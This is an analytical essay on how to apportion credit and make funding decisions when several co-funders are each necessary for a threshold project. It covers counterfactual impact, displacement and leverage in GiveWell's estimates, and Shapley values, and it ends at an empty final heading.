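# Dividing credit among co-funders who are each necessary but not sufficient

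## Projects that need several funders, and two questions about credit

In co-funding, several donors, foundations or public agencies pay for the same project. This is routine in science, global health and most kinds of philanthropy. When a project needed every one of its funders, each can truthfully say that nothing would have happened without its money, but crediting each with the whole result counts the same good several times. Joey Savoie (2018), in *Triple counting impact in EA*, raised this problem for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. A funder choosing its next grant faces a related difficulty, because what its money will achieve depends on what the other funders do.

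The problem is worst for threshold projects, which yield their value only if total funding reaches a minimum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* recounts an early example from David Hume, published in 1739–40. Two neighbors can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each sees that the whole project will fail if he doesn't do his part. Hume thought a thousand people could never agree to do the same, because each would look for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest.

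Chen, Tao and Yu (2021), in *Cooperation in Threshold Public Projects with Binary Actions*, model a project with a threshold τ, to which each participant gives either a fixed sum e or nothing. If the others give a total of E, one more contribution is pivotal, meaning that it brings the project up to its threshold, only when E < τ ≤ E + e. Chen and colleagues call a group minimal if it reaches the threshold but would fall short if any one member withdrew. In a minimal group of two or more, every funder is necessary and none is sufficient.

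### Why one funder is often not enough

Some projects need several funders simply because their budgets are large. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend. Its grants in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, so a team with a £3 million plan would have needed other funders too. The Alignment Project is itself funded by governments, companies and philanthropies, which have together contributed £27 million, according to *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The largest contribution listed there is £5.6 million from OpenAI, about a fifth of the total.

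A funder rich enough to pay for a whole project may still be unable to, because the grantee doesn't want all its money from one source. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, reports in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source such as Good Ventures, its largest funding partner. Policy groups have a particular reason to want this, since a right-of-center group is better placed with identifiably right-of-center funders, and a group working on European policy with European ones. If no funder may give more than half, a $3 million project needs at least $1.5 million from others, however rich its largest funder is.

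American tax law pushes the same way. A charity that fails to show broad public support becomes a private foundation, which is regulated much more strictly, and Nonprofit Issues describes how one large donor can "tip" a charity into that status. Under the usual test, described in the IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*, at least a third of a charity's support over five years must come from the general public. Gifts from any one private donor count toward that third only up to 2% of total support. (Money from governments and other public charities is exempt from the limit unless a donor earmarked it, as Public Counsel's *Public Support Test 2020* (2025) explains.) So a charity that gets 70% of its income from one foundation can show at most 32% public support, and it has to rely on a looser test that requires at least 10% and considers the charity's circumstances.

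Some projects are useless half-built. In *Toward a Theory of Charitable Fundraising*, Andreoni added fixed costs to the standard economic model of giving and found that this alone was enough to explain why charities hire fundraisers and line up large early gifts. With fixed costs, donors can get stuck giving nothing to a project they would all like to see, as Bracha, Menietti and Vesterlund summarize in *Seeds to Succeed*. Large early gifts guard against this.

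Real funding thresholds are seldom as clear-cut as those in models. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the discussion site LessWrong, wrote in its appeal for 2026 that it expected to shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million, unless it had firm enough promises of more. It put the cost of a normal year at about $2 million and was aiming for $3 million, so money above the threshold was still useful. One donation page, *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, shows $1,457,155 raised. If that were all the money Lightcone received, only donors who gave more than $57,155 could say that the organization would have closed without them.

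### The three-funder example

In a simpler case, a safety research project costs $3 million. Funders A, B and C have $1 million each and agree about what every outcome is worth. The finished project is worth 18 units of value, and an unfinished one is worth nothing. Each funder's outside option, the best other use of its $1 million, yields 5 units. A second version of the case differs only in that the finished project is worth 12 units.

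The table shows the total value from all $3 million, supposing that money paid into an unfinished project is lost.

| Who pays for the project | 18-unit version | 12-unit version |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 18 | 12 |
| Two of them | 5 | 5 |
| One of them | 10 | 10 |
| Nobody | 15 | 15 |

Joint funding produces 3 units more than separate spending when the project is worth 18, and 3 units less when it is worth 12. The worst result in both versions comes when two funders pay and the third does not.

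Suppose all three have paid for the 18-unit project, and A wants to know what its million achieved. The usual measure is counterfactual impact, which is the value of what happens with a funder's contribution minus the value of what would have happened without it. If B and C cannot take their money back, then without A the project stops two-thirds funded and is worth nothing. By this measure, A is responsible for all 18 units. B and C can each claim the same, so the three claims sum to 54 units from a project that produced 18. It would be more careful for each funder to subtract the 5 units its money could have produced elsewhere and claim 13, but the claims would still sum to 39.

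Each funder has the facts right. A compares the actual world with one in which only B and C paid, and B compares it with one in which only A and C paid. None of them compares it with a world in which all three spent their money elsewhere. That comparison shows that the group achieved 3 units.

The 12-unit version is more troubling because each funder can claim 12 units for a million dollars, well above the 5 it would have got elsewhere, yet the group does worse than if the project had never started. Sempere (2019) gives a larger example in *Shapley values*. Twenty people can either join a project worth 100 units that needs all of them, or each do a separate project worth 10. If each looks only at their own counterfactual impact, they all join the shared project, because 100 is more than 10, and together they produce 100 units instead of 200.

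### Credit for the past and decisions about the future

Someone who wants to know how much good A's million did may be after either of two things.

People may want to apportion credit, which means deciding how much of a finished project's known value belongs to each contributor. Lightcone did this for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the near future of AI whose website it helped to build. It gave itself about 30% of the credit and the writers the other 70%. The percentages add to 100 because this kind of credit is something people divide. They are Lightcone's own estimate, made in a fundraising appeal. Part of its case for its share was that no other team could have done the job comparably well, which is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Even people who think a good deal about dividing credit and about what would have happened otherwise find it hard to keep the two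 separate.

Or they may want to know, before anything has happened, whether to give. That depends on how the world would differ if they gave, and the funders' shares of credit need not add up to any particular total.

Parfit (1984) argued in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* that it is an error to choose between actions by working out one's share of the total. Carter retells his best-known case for a general audience in *Dilemmas*. A hundred miners are trapped in a flooding shaft, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift and save them. I could be one of the four, for a share of 25 lives, or I could go elsewhere and save 10 other people on my own. A fifth person is ready to take my place on the platform. Judging by shares, I should stay, since 25 is more than 10. But 110 people live if I go, and only 100 if I stay.

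Equal shares can also mislead in the opposite direction in the three-funder example. Suppose B and C have irrevocably paid for the 12-unit project. A's equal share would be 4 units, less than its outside option of 5, so if A is guided by its share, it spends its money elsewhere. The total is then 5 units instead of the 12 they would have had if A had paid. Equal shares may still be a fair way to give credit afterwards, but a fair division of credit can be a bad guide to what to do next. Credit still has some bearing on later decisions, because donors look at track records when they choose whom to support, but that is different from basing a funding decision directly on the shares.

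### What the other funders will do

The last case depended on B and C having already paid. Much of the disagreement about how co-funders should reason arises because people make different assumptions about whether the other funders have already paid, often without saying so.

If the others are **already committed**, A can take their money as given. It then chooses between finishing the project and getting 5 units elsewhere, and it should pay in both versions. Even without a signed agreement, a funder counts as committed if it is certain to give regardless of what A does, perhaps for family reasons. But donors can abuse this assumption. In one of Sempere's examples, Alice deliberately waits until Bob has given so that she can credit herself with all of a joint project's value and him with none.

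Suppose instead that B and C are free to respond, and would get their money back and spend it elsewhere if A declined. The world without A's contribution would then be worth 15 units, so A's counterfactual impact is 3 units in the 18-unit version and minus 3 in the 12-unit version. A funder can claim all 18 units only if its partners could not have withdrawn.

A funder outside the group can also respond to A's decision. Suppose B and C are committed again, and a funder D, with $1 million and the same 5-unit outside option, will step in if A stays out. If A contributes, the project produces 18 units and D's money earns 5 elsewhere. If A stays out, D completes the project and A's money earns the 5. The total is 23 either way, so A's contribution makes no difference. This is called funging, which means displacing money that another funder would have given to the same project. In practice, A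 can only estimate the chance that D will step in. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, put the chance that one of two large malaria funders would replace its money for a preventive drug program at 20% in one case and at 65% in Togo. If D had a 20% chance of stepping in, A's expected impact would be 10.4 units, and at 65% it would be about 4.6, compared with 13 if D did not exist.

What D would otherwise fund matters as much as whether D intends to step in. If D is sure to step in but would otherwise spend its million on something worth only 2 units, A does more good by leaving the project to D. Abraham Rowe (2025) argues more generally, in *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less...*, that what the money would otherwise have done is often more important than how much good a project does per dollar.

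Leverage, the reverse of funging, is causing another funder to give money it would have used elsewhere. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) works through an imaginary case in which a charity buys $5,000 worth of pills, which leads a government to spend $5,000 handing them out, and together they save 1,000 lives. GiveWell credits the charity with 750 of those lives, because the government's money would otherwise have saved 250 elsewhere.

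Funders who can respond to one another can also free-ride, which means withholding money from a project they value because they expect others to pay for it. If A, B and C are the only funders, this cannot work, since the project fails if any of them holds back, and funders with identical values have little motive to try it. Free-riding becomes possible if there is a fourth funder, D, or if the funders' values differ slightly. *Philanthropic coordination*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two donors who have the same favorite charity but different second choices. Each gives to its second choice because it expects the other to fund the favorite, so the favorite gets nothing.

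Finally, the funders may be **deciding jointly**. They then compare the top and bottom rows of the table, fund the 18-unit project and turn down the 12-unit one. Funders who share values have nothing to bargain over, so their only obstacle is finding out what the others know and intend. The Stanford Encyclopedia reserves the term "coordination problem" for situations like this, where the obstacle is missing information rather than conflicting interests.

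There are three main ways to reason about such cases. The first is to count the difference a single funder makes, its counterfactual impact as defined above. The second, which Sempere prefers, is to split the total among the funders according to their Shapley values. A funder's Shapley value is its added value averaged over every order in which the funders could join. The third is to treat the decision as a coordination game, in which each funder's best choice depends on what it expects the others to choose.

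## Counting only the difference one funder makes

A funder that reasons by counterfactual impact compares what happens if it pays with what happens if it doesn't, and picks the better outcome. The outcome if it doesn't pay is hard to predict because it depends on what everyone else would do.

In the three-funder example, funder C should pay for the 18-unit project whether or not A and B could take their money back. It should pay for the 12-unit project if A and B are committed, but not if they would otherwise spend their money elsewhere.

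In the 12-unit version, if each of the three funders regards the other two as committed, joining is right for each of them. But together they get 12 units instead of the 15 they would get by spending separately.

This depends a lot on when the funders decide, not just on counterfactual reasoning. Suppose they decide one after another, nobody gets a refund, and each can predict what the later ones will do. The table shows the total value that follows from each funder's choice.

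| Who is deciding | 18-unit version: pays / doesn't | 12-unit version: pays / doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The first funder | 18 / 15 | 12 / 15 |
| The second, after the first has paid | 18 / 10 | 12 / 10 |
| The third, after both have paid | 18 / 5 | 12 / 5 |

The 10 in the middle row is what the last two funders earn elsewhere after the first has lost its million. In the 12-unit version, the first funder can see that paying would lower the total from 15 to 12, so it declines and the project never starts. Counterfactual reasoning gives the right answer in both versions. But if the first funder pays anyway, perhaps because it overrates the project, the other two should follow, even if they judge it correctly.

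### When another funder might have paid

Most funders know less than C does. Somebody else may or may not be willing to pay for the project, and they have to guess. Let p be the chance that another funder would have paid, v the project's value, and w the value of what that funder does with its money instead. Then:

impact = (1 − p)v + pw

With probability 1 − p, nobody else would have paid, and the contribution adds all of v. With probability p, the project would have happened anyway, and the contribution only frees the other funder's money to do w worth of good. The expected value is therefore (1 − p)v + pw, which the funder compares with the good its money could do elsewhere. When funder D had a 20% chance of stepping in, v was 18 and w was 5, so A's contribution was worth 15.4 units, or 10.4 more than A's money would have produced elsewhere.

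A funder should pass up a good project to avoid displacing another funder only if the other funder would spend the freed money worse than the first would have spent its own. If D's alternative were worth 2 units instead of 5, A should pay only if it thought D had less than about an 81% chance of stepping in.

GiveWell's *The fungibility question* reports estimates for seasonal malaria chemoprevention, which gives young children preventive drugs. The likely replacement funders were the Global Fund and the US President's Malaria Initiative. GiveWell thought money displaced from them would do about 14% as much good as the drug program. In Sokoto State, Nigeria, where it put p at 20%, a grant was therefore worth 0.8v + 0.2 × 0.14v, or about 0.83v. In Togo, where it put p at 65%, the same calculation gives about 0.44v.

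GiveWell's final estimates were about 30 times the value of giving people cash in Sokoto and about 11 times in Togo. Dividing out the displacement, and ignoring other adjustments, gives roughly 36 and 25. Sokoto would still be ahead, but by a factor of about 1.5 rather than nearly 3. The guess about Togo also mattered for whether the program qualified. On the same rough arithmetic, a guess of 80% instead of 65% would have put it just below GiveWell's bar for its top charities, which was 8 times cash.

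A reader asked in the comments where such percentages came from and why they weren't 5% or 80%. A staff member replied that they were "necessarily subjective guesses", and that GiveWell had to pick a figure to decide on the grants. The value of the displaced money is also a guess. The same staff member estimated for another reader that Global Fund money was worth about 4.5 times cash, and money from Gavi, which pays for vaccines, about 2 times. Displacing Gavi's money would therefore reduce a grant's value more, because that money would do less good elsewhere.

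GiveWell's (2024) best guess was that displacement cut the drug program's cost-effectiveness in Burkina Faso by 43%, with a middle range of 23% to 64%. For bed nets in Uganda, the cut was 32%, with a range of 14% to 58%. Across the Burkina Faso range, a grant keeps between 36% and 77% of its value. Uncertainty about displacement alone could easily lead a funder to rank two good programs in the wrong order.

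### What happened when a funder said no

One way to check these guesses is to look at projects a funder turned down and see who paid instead. GiveWell's *What Happened in Areas Where AMF Considered Funding a Distribution* (2016) did this on a small scale. The Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which buys insecticide-treated nets, had considered five distributions in 2012 and 2013 and funded none.

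| Country | Nets under discussion | What happened without AMF |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 0.5 to 1.8 million | A major funder filled the gap within a couple of months |
| Senegal | About 600,000 | About six months' delay |
| Sierra Leone | More than 3 million | Six to nine months' delay |
| Togo | 500,000 | At least 18 months' delay |
| Cameroon | 2 to 12 million | About three years' delay |

Other funders paid, or had arranged to pay, in all five cases, but delays matter because the nets protect people from malaria. The campaign in Sierra Leone was delayed into an Ebola outbreak, and Cameroon had an upsurge of malaria in 2015, which one expert thought was probably due to old nets wearing out. Defining p as the chance that anybody ever pays would ignore delays, put p near 100%, and make AMF's money seem replaceable.

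For projects like these, 1 − p is better read as the share of the benefit that people would have missed. If countries replace nets every three years, a six-month delay takes up a sixth of a cycle and an 18-month delay takes up half. The delays in the table average about 14 months, or nearly 40% of a cycle. This is close to GiveWell's 2017 guess that a marginal net distribution had about a 40% chance of going unfunded without AMF. (Its guess for the preventive drugs was 70%.) The match is only weak support for the guess, because there are just five cases and GiveWell hadn't fully investigated whether a shortage of money caused the delays.

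GiveWell has not followed this up with a systematic study. In 2024 it gave the Center for Global Development, a think tank, $197,000 to ask health ministries and other funders why they leave such cheap ways of saving lives unfunded. It also planned to look back at "close calls", campaigns it had nearly funded. But GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, published in December 2025, reports that most of the planned work on other funders had not begun. GiveWell had postponed this work because of cuts in US foreign aid, and scored its progress at 5 out of 10.

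The same review did find a large error in a related estimate, of how many people would have nets without a campaign. GiveWell had assumed only 5–10%. After checking surveys and talking to experts, it concluded that about 25–30% of children under five would be sleeping under nets from other sources. The correction lowered the estimated cost-effectiveness of net campaigns by 20–25%, though it didn't change any grant decisions. There is no strong reason to expect the guesses about other funders to be more accurate.

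Since the aid cuts, GiveWell has often judged that nobody else would pay. It saw a low risk of crowding out other funders when it paid for more preventive drugs in Chad, according to *Malaria Consortium — SMC Expansion in Chad (June 2025)*. In August 2025 it gave $9.6 million to deliver nets in Ituri, a province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), and did not believe any other funder would fill the gap. It had already bought 4.4 million nets for that campaign. That earlier grant was therefore like the contributions of A and B in the three-funder example, because the money had been spent and the nets were of little use until somebody paid to hand them out.

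Displacement still happens, though. In 2026 GiveWell made its largest grant ever, $276 million for about 92 million nets in the DRC. It expects the grant to avert about 67,000 deaths but thinks half of the nets would have reached people anyway.

A funder can also avoid some of the guesswork by making its payment conditional. In April 2025 GiveWell guaranteed funding for preventive malaria drugs in six countries, including Togo. In February 2026 it reported that it had also committed about $12 million to malaria prevention, to be spent only if promised US money fails to arrive. Some of its other grants require the recipient to return unused money if US funding resumes in time.

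If another funder would pay without the grant, an ordinary grant frees that funder's money, which does w units of good. A conditional grant instead lets the first funder keep its money and spend it on its own outside option. By the displacement formula, the condition is therefore worth p times the difference between the value of that outside option and w. With p at 65%, an outside option worth 5 and w at 2, that is almost 2 units. The risk is that the other funder hears of the guarantee and feels free to withdraw. This risk is probably small when the other funder is the US government and the sum is $12 million, but it would be larger between two foundations that talk every week.

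### Counting a co-payer's money

A grant can also draw in money from another funder, which raises the question of how to count that funder's costs. GiveWell has used three methods over the years and compares them in its pills example. In the example, a charity and a government spend $5,000 each to save 1,000 lives, and the government's money would otherwise have saved 250.

If a charity and a government each spent $5,000 on a program that saved 1,000 lives, GiveWell's 2011 method would have counted both costs equally, giving $10,000 for 1,000 lives, or $10 per life. From 2014 to 2016, GiveWell discounted the government's costs. If the government's money would have done half as much good per dollar elsewhere, GiveWell would have counted only half of it, giving $7,500 for 1,000 lives, or $7.50 per life. Since 2017, it has counted only the charity's $5,000 as a cost and subtracted the 250 lives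 the government's money would have saved elsewhere, giving $5,000 for 750 lives, or about $6.67 per life.

The three methods can lead to different decisions. Suppose a donor could instead give its $5,000 to a charity that works alone and saves a life for every $7. The first two methods favor that charity, and the third favors the pills. If the donor chooses the pills, 1,000 people live. If it chooses the other charity, that charity saves about 714 people and the government saves 250, for a total of about 964. The third method gives the right answer because only it compares those two totals.

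In general, if co-payers cover a share k of the costs, and their money would have done r times as much good per dollar elsewhere, the third method multiplies the first method's cost-effectiveness by (1 − kr)/(1 − k). For the pills, k and r are both one half, so the multiplier is 1.5. If r is 1, the co-payers' money would have done just as much good elsewhere, and there is no adjustment. If r is more than 1, the charity has drawn money away from something better, and the multiplier is below 1.

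Counting only the difference one funder makes greatly changed GiveWell's 2017 estimates for some charities. Governments and drug companies paid about 60% of the cost of the deworming programs that the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative supported, and the charity's estimated cost-effectiveness was double what it had been when all costs counted equally. For Helen Keller International's vitamin A program, where others paid about 25% of the cost, the estimate rose by about 10%. The Against Malaria Foundation's estimate fell by about 20%, because GiveWell expected the charity to displace some money from other funders and attract little.

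The weak point is r, because nobody observes how a government would otherwise have spent its money. GiveWell assumed in 2017 that this alternative spending would do about 75% as much good as cash transfers, but said it wasn't confident of this. It also left out long-run effects, such as a government taking over a program that a charity has shown to work.

The 2026 grant for nets in the DRC involves co-funding on a much larger scale. According to GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”*, the grant covers only about 30% of the expected distribution costs, and the Global Fund will probably pay most of the rest. Dividing GiveWell's $276 million by 67,000 deaths averted gives about $4,100 per death, but this leaves out the Global Fund's money and what else that money might have bought.

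### Funders who share a budget

Displacement is strongest among funders who want the same things. GiveWell (2021) gives the example of a donor who sends $50 to Helen Keller International for vitamin A supplements. GiveWell had planned to fill that gap first and spend the rest of its money on nets. Because of the donation, it can spend $50 less on supplements and $50 more on nets, so the donor has in effect bought nets.

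*Giving Multipliers* (Flynn-Do 2022), a Founders Pledge report on charities that raise money for other charities, extended this idea to a whole community of funders. It treats funders such as GiveWell and Open Philanthropy as a single agent with one budget, which funds projects from best to worst until the money runs out. The best project still unfunded sets what Flynn-Do calls the community bar.

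Suppose an outsider gives to a project above the bar. The community would have funded that project anyway, so it moves its own money to the project at the bar. In the displacement formula, p is 1 and w is the value of the project at the bar. The outsider's gift is therefore worth only as much as a gift to the project at the bar, however good the outsider's chosen project is. An outsider who gives to a project below the bar displaces no other funding, so the gift adds the full value of what it funds.

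Under the model, a fundraising charity is worth funding if each dollar spent on it brings in more than a dollar for projects at or above the bar, no matter how far above the bar they are.

Flynn-Do admits that the assumptions are unrealistic. Real funders disagree about values and evidence, and some of them see opportunities that others don't, so there is no single bar for funding. A gift also doesn't always displace an equal amount of other funders' money. Some funders are reluctant to pay for an organization's whole budget, so an outside gift can attract money instead.

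The model is also hard to apply to threshold projects, because it assumes that each extra dollar a project receives does slightly less than the one before. A project that needs $3 million does nothing with the first $2 million, so ranking projects by the value of the next dollar would keep it at the bottom of the list permanently. A real single agent would avoid this by comparing whole projects, and would fund the 18-unit one and turn down the 12-unit one. But actual funders decide separately, and if each considers only what its next dollar would buy, none will start.

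### Lumpy benefits

Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, use this difficulty to object to how effective altruists compare charities. They say that evaluators rely on "myopic marginalism", which means working out what a charity achieved per dollar in the past and assuming that the next dollar will do about as well. This works for bed nets, because each additional net does about as much good as the one before, but it fails when benefits are lumpy, meaning that they arrive all at once when effort or money reaches a certain level.

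Their simplest example is a farmer whose field is full of rocks that each take two people to lift. One worker alone moves nothing, so a farmer who judged the second worker by the first one's results would never hire anybody. A funder would make the same mistake with the 18-unit project if it saw that $2 million had so far achieved nothing and concluded that the third million would achieve nothing too.

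Evaluators know that averages can mislead. GiveWell gives the example of a mosquito net program whose first $1 million saves a life for every $5,000 and whose next $2 million saves one for every $8,000. The average is about $6,700 per life, which is too low for anyone who gives after the first $1 million. GiveWell therefore assesses specific funding gaps rather than whole organizations when it makes grants. When benefits are lumpy, the average can instead be too pessimistic, because the next dollar may do far more good than any before it.

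Côté and Steuwer are most concerned with campaigns against harmful customs. Footbinding lasted for about a thousand years in China and died out within a generation once a large enough minority had given it up. While such a custom is nearly universal, families that abandon it are worse off because their daughters struggle to marry. Persuading the first few families therefore shows no benefit and may even harm them, whereas persuading the family that tips the balance brings all the benefits at once. A charity whose campaign is still short of the tipping point will look useless, however close it is.

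Côté and Steuwer agree that Shapley values can fix this in principle, by looking at groups instead of individuals. But computing them requires knowing what every possible coalition would achieve. The method works for the farmer, who knows that two people can lift a rock. Nobody knows in advance how many families it takes to end a custom, and evidence from other countries or customs may not carry over.

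They allow an exception for projects like a water treatment plant. The plant is useless until somebody pays its fixed costs, but engineers can estimate those costs, and once they are paid, each day of operation brings the same benefit. Many co-funded projects are more like the plant than like footbinding. The funders of a research project with a $3 million budget know the target, but they don't know how much the others will give.

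### Giving when the total is uncertain

A donor in that position can decide without past returns by estimating the chance that its gift will be pivotal and multiplying that by the value of the project. Suppose a donor has $10,000 for the 18-unit project and thinks the others' total is equally likely to be anywhere between $2 million and $3 million. The gift is pivotal if that total is within $10,000 of the target, which has a 1% chance. The expected value of giving is 1% of 18 units, or 0.18 units, while the same $10,000 would produce only 0.05 units elsewhere. The donor should give, even though there is a 99% chance that the project will fall short and the gift will achieve nothing.

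A donor who calculates this way must not also divide the 18 units among the contributors, because the small chance of being pivotal already accounts for other people providing most of the money. A proportional share for $10,000 out of $3 million would be 0.06 units, and 1% of that is 0.0006, which would make almost any threshold project look hopeless.

The gift's value depends heavily on how the donor spreads its probabilities over what the others might give. Suppose it still expects them to give $2.5 million on average, but now thinks the total follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $200,000. The chance of being pivotal drops from 1% to about 0.09%, and the gift is worth about 0.016 units, a third of what the same money would achieve elsewhere. Few donors could say with any confidence which of the two forecasts they believed.

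Uncertainty about the target causes a similar problem. If the donor knows only that the others could be anywhere from zero to $20 million short, and thinks every gap in that range equally likely, $10,000 has a 0.05% chance of completing the project and is worth 0.009 units. The charities Côté and Steuwer discuss are in roughly this position. Their donors can still calculate an expected value, but it depends mostly on how wide a range they chose. Côté and Steuwer think a donor may reasonably prefer programs with better-measured results for this reason, but that rationality doesn't require it, so giving to either kind is permissible. That seems right for campaigns with an unknown tipping point, but it is too pessimistic for projects with a budget and a list of likely funders, where asking a few people can narrow the range a good deal.

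Sometimes a small gift cannot be pivotal. If the only other funders are A and B, who each give either $1 million or nothing, they contribute $2 million at most, and another $10,000 can't complete the project. If a large funder intends to make up any shortfall, the small gift saves that funder $10,000, and its impact is whatever the large funder does with that money.

None of this stops donors from funding the 12-unit project. Under the original forecast, a $10,000 gift to it is worth 0.12 units, compared with 0.05 elsewhere, so every small donor who makes the calculation should give. If the project is funded, $3 million will have produced 12 units instead of the 15 it could have produced elsewhere.

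### Why the impacts need not add up

Critics of counterfactual impact often point out that when three funders each claim all 18 units of a project's value, their claims add up to 54, so at least one seems to be wrong. The standard defense is that the claims shouldn't be added. Each is the loss if one particular funder held back, and no combination of funders holding back would lose 54 units, so the sum doesn't measure anything.

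The impacts can also add up to too little. Suppose a fourth funder had also put in a million, and the project had no use for the extra money. Any one of the four could then have withdrawn without stopping the project. By the same measure, each is responsible for none of the 18 units, so their impacts sum to zero, even though the four together made the project possible.

The defense is correct for funding decisions. A funder that wants to know what will happen if it says no should use its own counterfactual impact, not a number scaled down so that everyone's shares fit the total. But the defense doesn't cover claims that appear side by side in annual reports, because readers will add them up whether or not they should.

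But the defense doesn't help with the 12-unit project. The group should compare 12 with 15, but no single funder faces that comparison when it takes the others' payments as given. If the funders decide in order, the first one does face it, as the table of successive decisions showed. If all three decide at once, none of them faces it, so if they expect each other to pay, they will all pay, and each will have made its best choice given what the others did. To change that, one of them would have to talk to the others first, because more careful counting by any one funder wouldn't be enough.

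## Dividing the value by Shapley's rule

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing what a group achieves among its members. The rule averages how much each member adds on joining, over every order in which the members could join, so it does not single out any funder as the one who came last and completed the project. Shapley's *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967) describes the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

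The calculation requires a value for every coalition, meaning every subset of the funders acting together. The value v(S) is what coalition S could achieve without the other funders, and n is the number of funders.

Shapley didn't start from orders of joining. He started from conditions that a reasonable division should meet and proved that only one division meets them all. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* gives three such axioms. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *The Shapley Value*, part of a game theory course, list the conditions separately, which makes four:

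- The shares add up to the value of the full coalition.
- Two funders who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
- A funder who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- If the same funders support two unrelated projects, each funder's share of the two together is the sum of its shares in each.

The last condition is the hardest to defend as fair, but the result doesn't depend on it. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, replaced it and the condition about funders who add nothing with the requirement that a funder's share never fall when the value it adds to every coalition stays the same or grows, and arrived at the same rule.

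As a formula, funder i's share is:

sum, over every coalition S without i, of [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here s is the number of funders in S. The difference on the right is what i adds to S. The fraction in front is the proportion of the n! possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Three funders can join in six orders. All three are necessary to the 18-unit project, so whoever joins last adds all 18 units. A joins last in two of the six orders, so its share is 18 × 2/6, or 6 units. B and C get 6 each by the same reasoning. The shares add up to 18, whereas the funders' counterfactual impacts added up to 54.

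Now suppose A has $2 million and B and C still have $1 million each. The project still costs $3 million, so A and either of the others can fund it.

| Order of joining | Whose money is pivotal |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A is pivotal in four orders out of six and gets 12 units. B and C get 3 each. A provides half the money but gets two thirds of the credit, because B and C can replace each other and nobody can replace A. Dividing credit by counterfactual impact would give A all 18 units and the other two nothing.

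With only two funders, Shapley's rule gives each what it could have achieved alone, plus half of what the two gain by acting together. Sempere applies this to leverage with an example in which the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on nets and thereby draws in $400,000 from the Gates Foundation, which would otherwise have spent it on something half as valuable. Measured in dollars' worth of nets, the two could have achieved $1 million and $200,000 separately, and together they achieve $1.4 million. The gain is $200,000, so the shares are $1.1 million and $300,000. Their counterfactual impacts would be $1.2 million and $400,000, which add up to $200,000 more than the two achieved.

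Funging works the same way, except that the funders split a loss instead of a gain. Suppose the British aid department would have put $500,000 into the nets if the charity had stayed out, but instead spends it on something half as good. Alone, the charity could have achieved $1 million of value and the department $500,000. Together they achieve only $1.25 million, so they split the $250,000 loss equally, and the charity gets credit for $875,000 and the department for $375,000.

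Three funders form seven coalitions and twenty form more than a million, so exact calculation soon becomes impractical unless many of the funders are interchangeable. Threshold projects are fairly easy, since a coalition's value depends only on whether its money reaches the target. But if nobody knows the target, as in the campaigns that Côté and Steuwer discuss, the coalition values can't be calculated.

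### Who counts as one funder

Shapley's axioms determine the shares only after someone has decided who the players are. Suppose A splits its $1 million between two legal entities, and the 18-unit project needs both. There are now four necessary funders, and each gets a quarter of the credit. B and C each drop from 6 units to 4.5, while A's two entities together get 9, which raises A's share from a third to a half. If A split the same $1 million among ten entities, all of them necessary, it would get ten twelfths of the credit, or 15 units.

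Merging, by contrast, reduces the funders' combined share. If B and C pool their money in a joint fund, there are only two players, and each gets 9 units of credit. B and C got 12 units between them when they funded separately.

Splitting doesn't always raise a funder's total Shapley value, although Sempere (2020), in *Shapley values II*, concluded from cases like these that agents who want a high Shapley value have a reason to split as much as possible. In the example where A has $2 million, splitting A into two $1 million funders makes four equal players, any three of whom can pay for the project. Each gets 4.5 units, so A's total falls from 12 to 9. A had received extra credit because no coalition could fund the project without its $2 million, and it loses this advantage by splitting. Whether splitting raises a funder's total depends on whether the pieces are still indispensable.

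One way to stop funders from gaining credit by splitting or merging is to treat every dollar as a player. If the project needs all 3 million of its dollars, each dollar gets an equal fraction of the 18 units, so a funder's share is proportional to the money it gave. The same holds when there is money to spare, because any dollar can replace any other. With $2 million from A and $1 million each from B and C, the shares become 9, 4.5 and 4.5. But the funders could have divided the credit in proportion to their contributions without game theory, and this division does not reflect that the project could not have gone ahead without A.

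It also ignores anyone who contributed something other than money. In Sempere's example, a $5,000 donation saves a life and four parties are necessary: the donor, the charity, GiveWell (which recommended the charity), and the philosopher Peter Singer (who popularized this sort of giving). The donor's counterfactual impact is one life, but the donor's Shapley value is a quarter of a life, so saving a life seems to cost $20,000. With a hundred necessary parties, it would seem to cost $500,000. A charity that switched to reporting Shapley values would look worse than its competitors even if its work hadn't changed.

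The effect differs between organizations, so it also changes how they compare. In another of Sempere's examples, an Indian state of 10 million people spends $60 million and vaccinates 30% of them. An NGO then spends $100,000 on reminders, which raise the rate to 35%. The reminders are useless without the vaccines, so the state and the NGO each get credit for half of the extra 500,000 vaccinations. The NGO's cost per vaccination is 40 cents, and the state's is $18.46. If we instead count the state as ten separate departments, all of them necessary, the spending and the number of vaccinations stay the same, but the NGO becomes one of eleven players. It gets credit for about 45,000 vaccinations, at $2.20 each, while the departments' cost falls only slightly, to about $17.40. The NGO goes from being 46 times as cost-effective as the government to 8 times.

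David Manheim's *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls the Shapley value the "indisputably correct" way to think about impact when people cooperate. A footnote adds that the division is unique only after one has decided whether to allocate credit to groups or individuals, and whether to split it by group, by time spent or by something else. Those decisions can change a funder's share more than the choice between Shapley's rule and a cruder one.

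### Choosing the larger share

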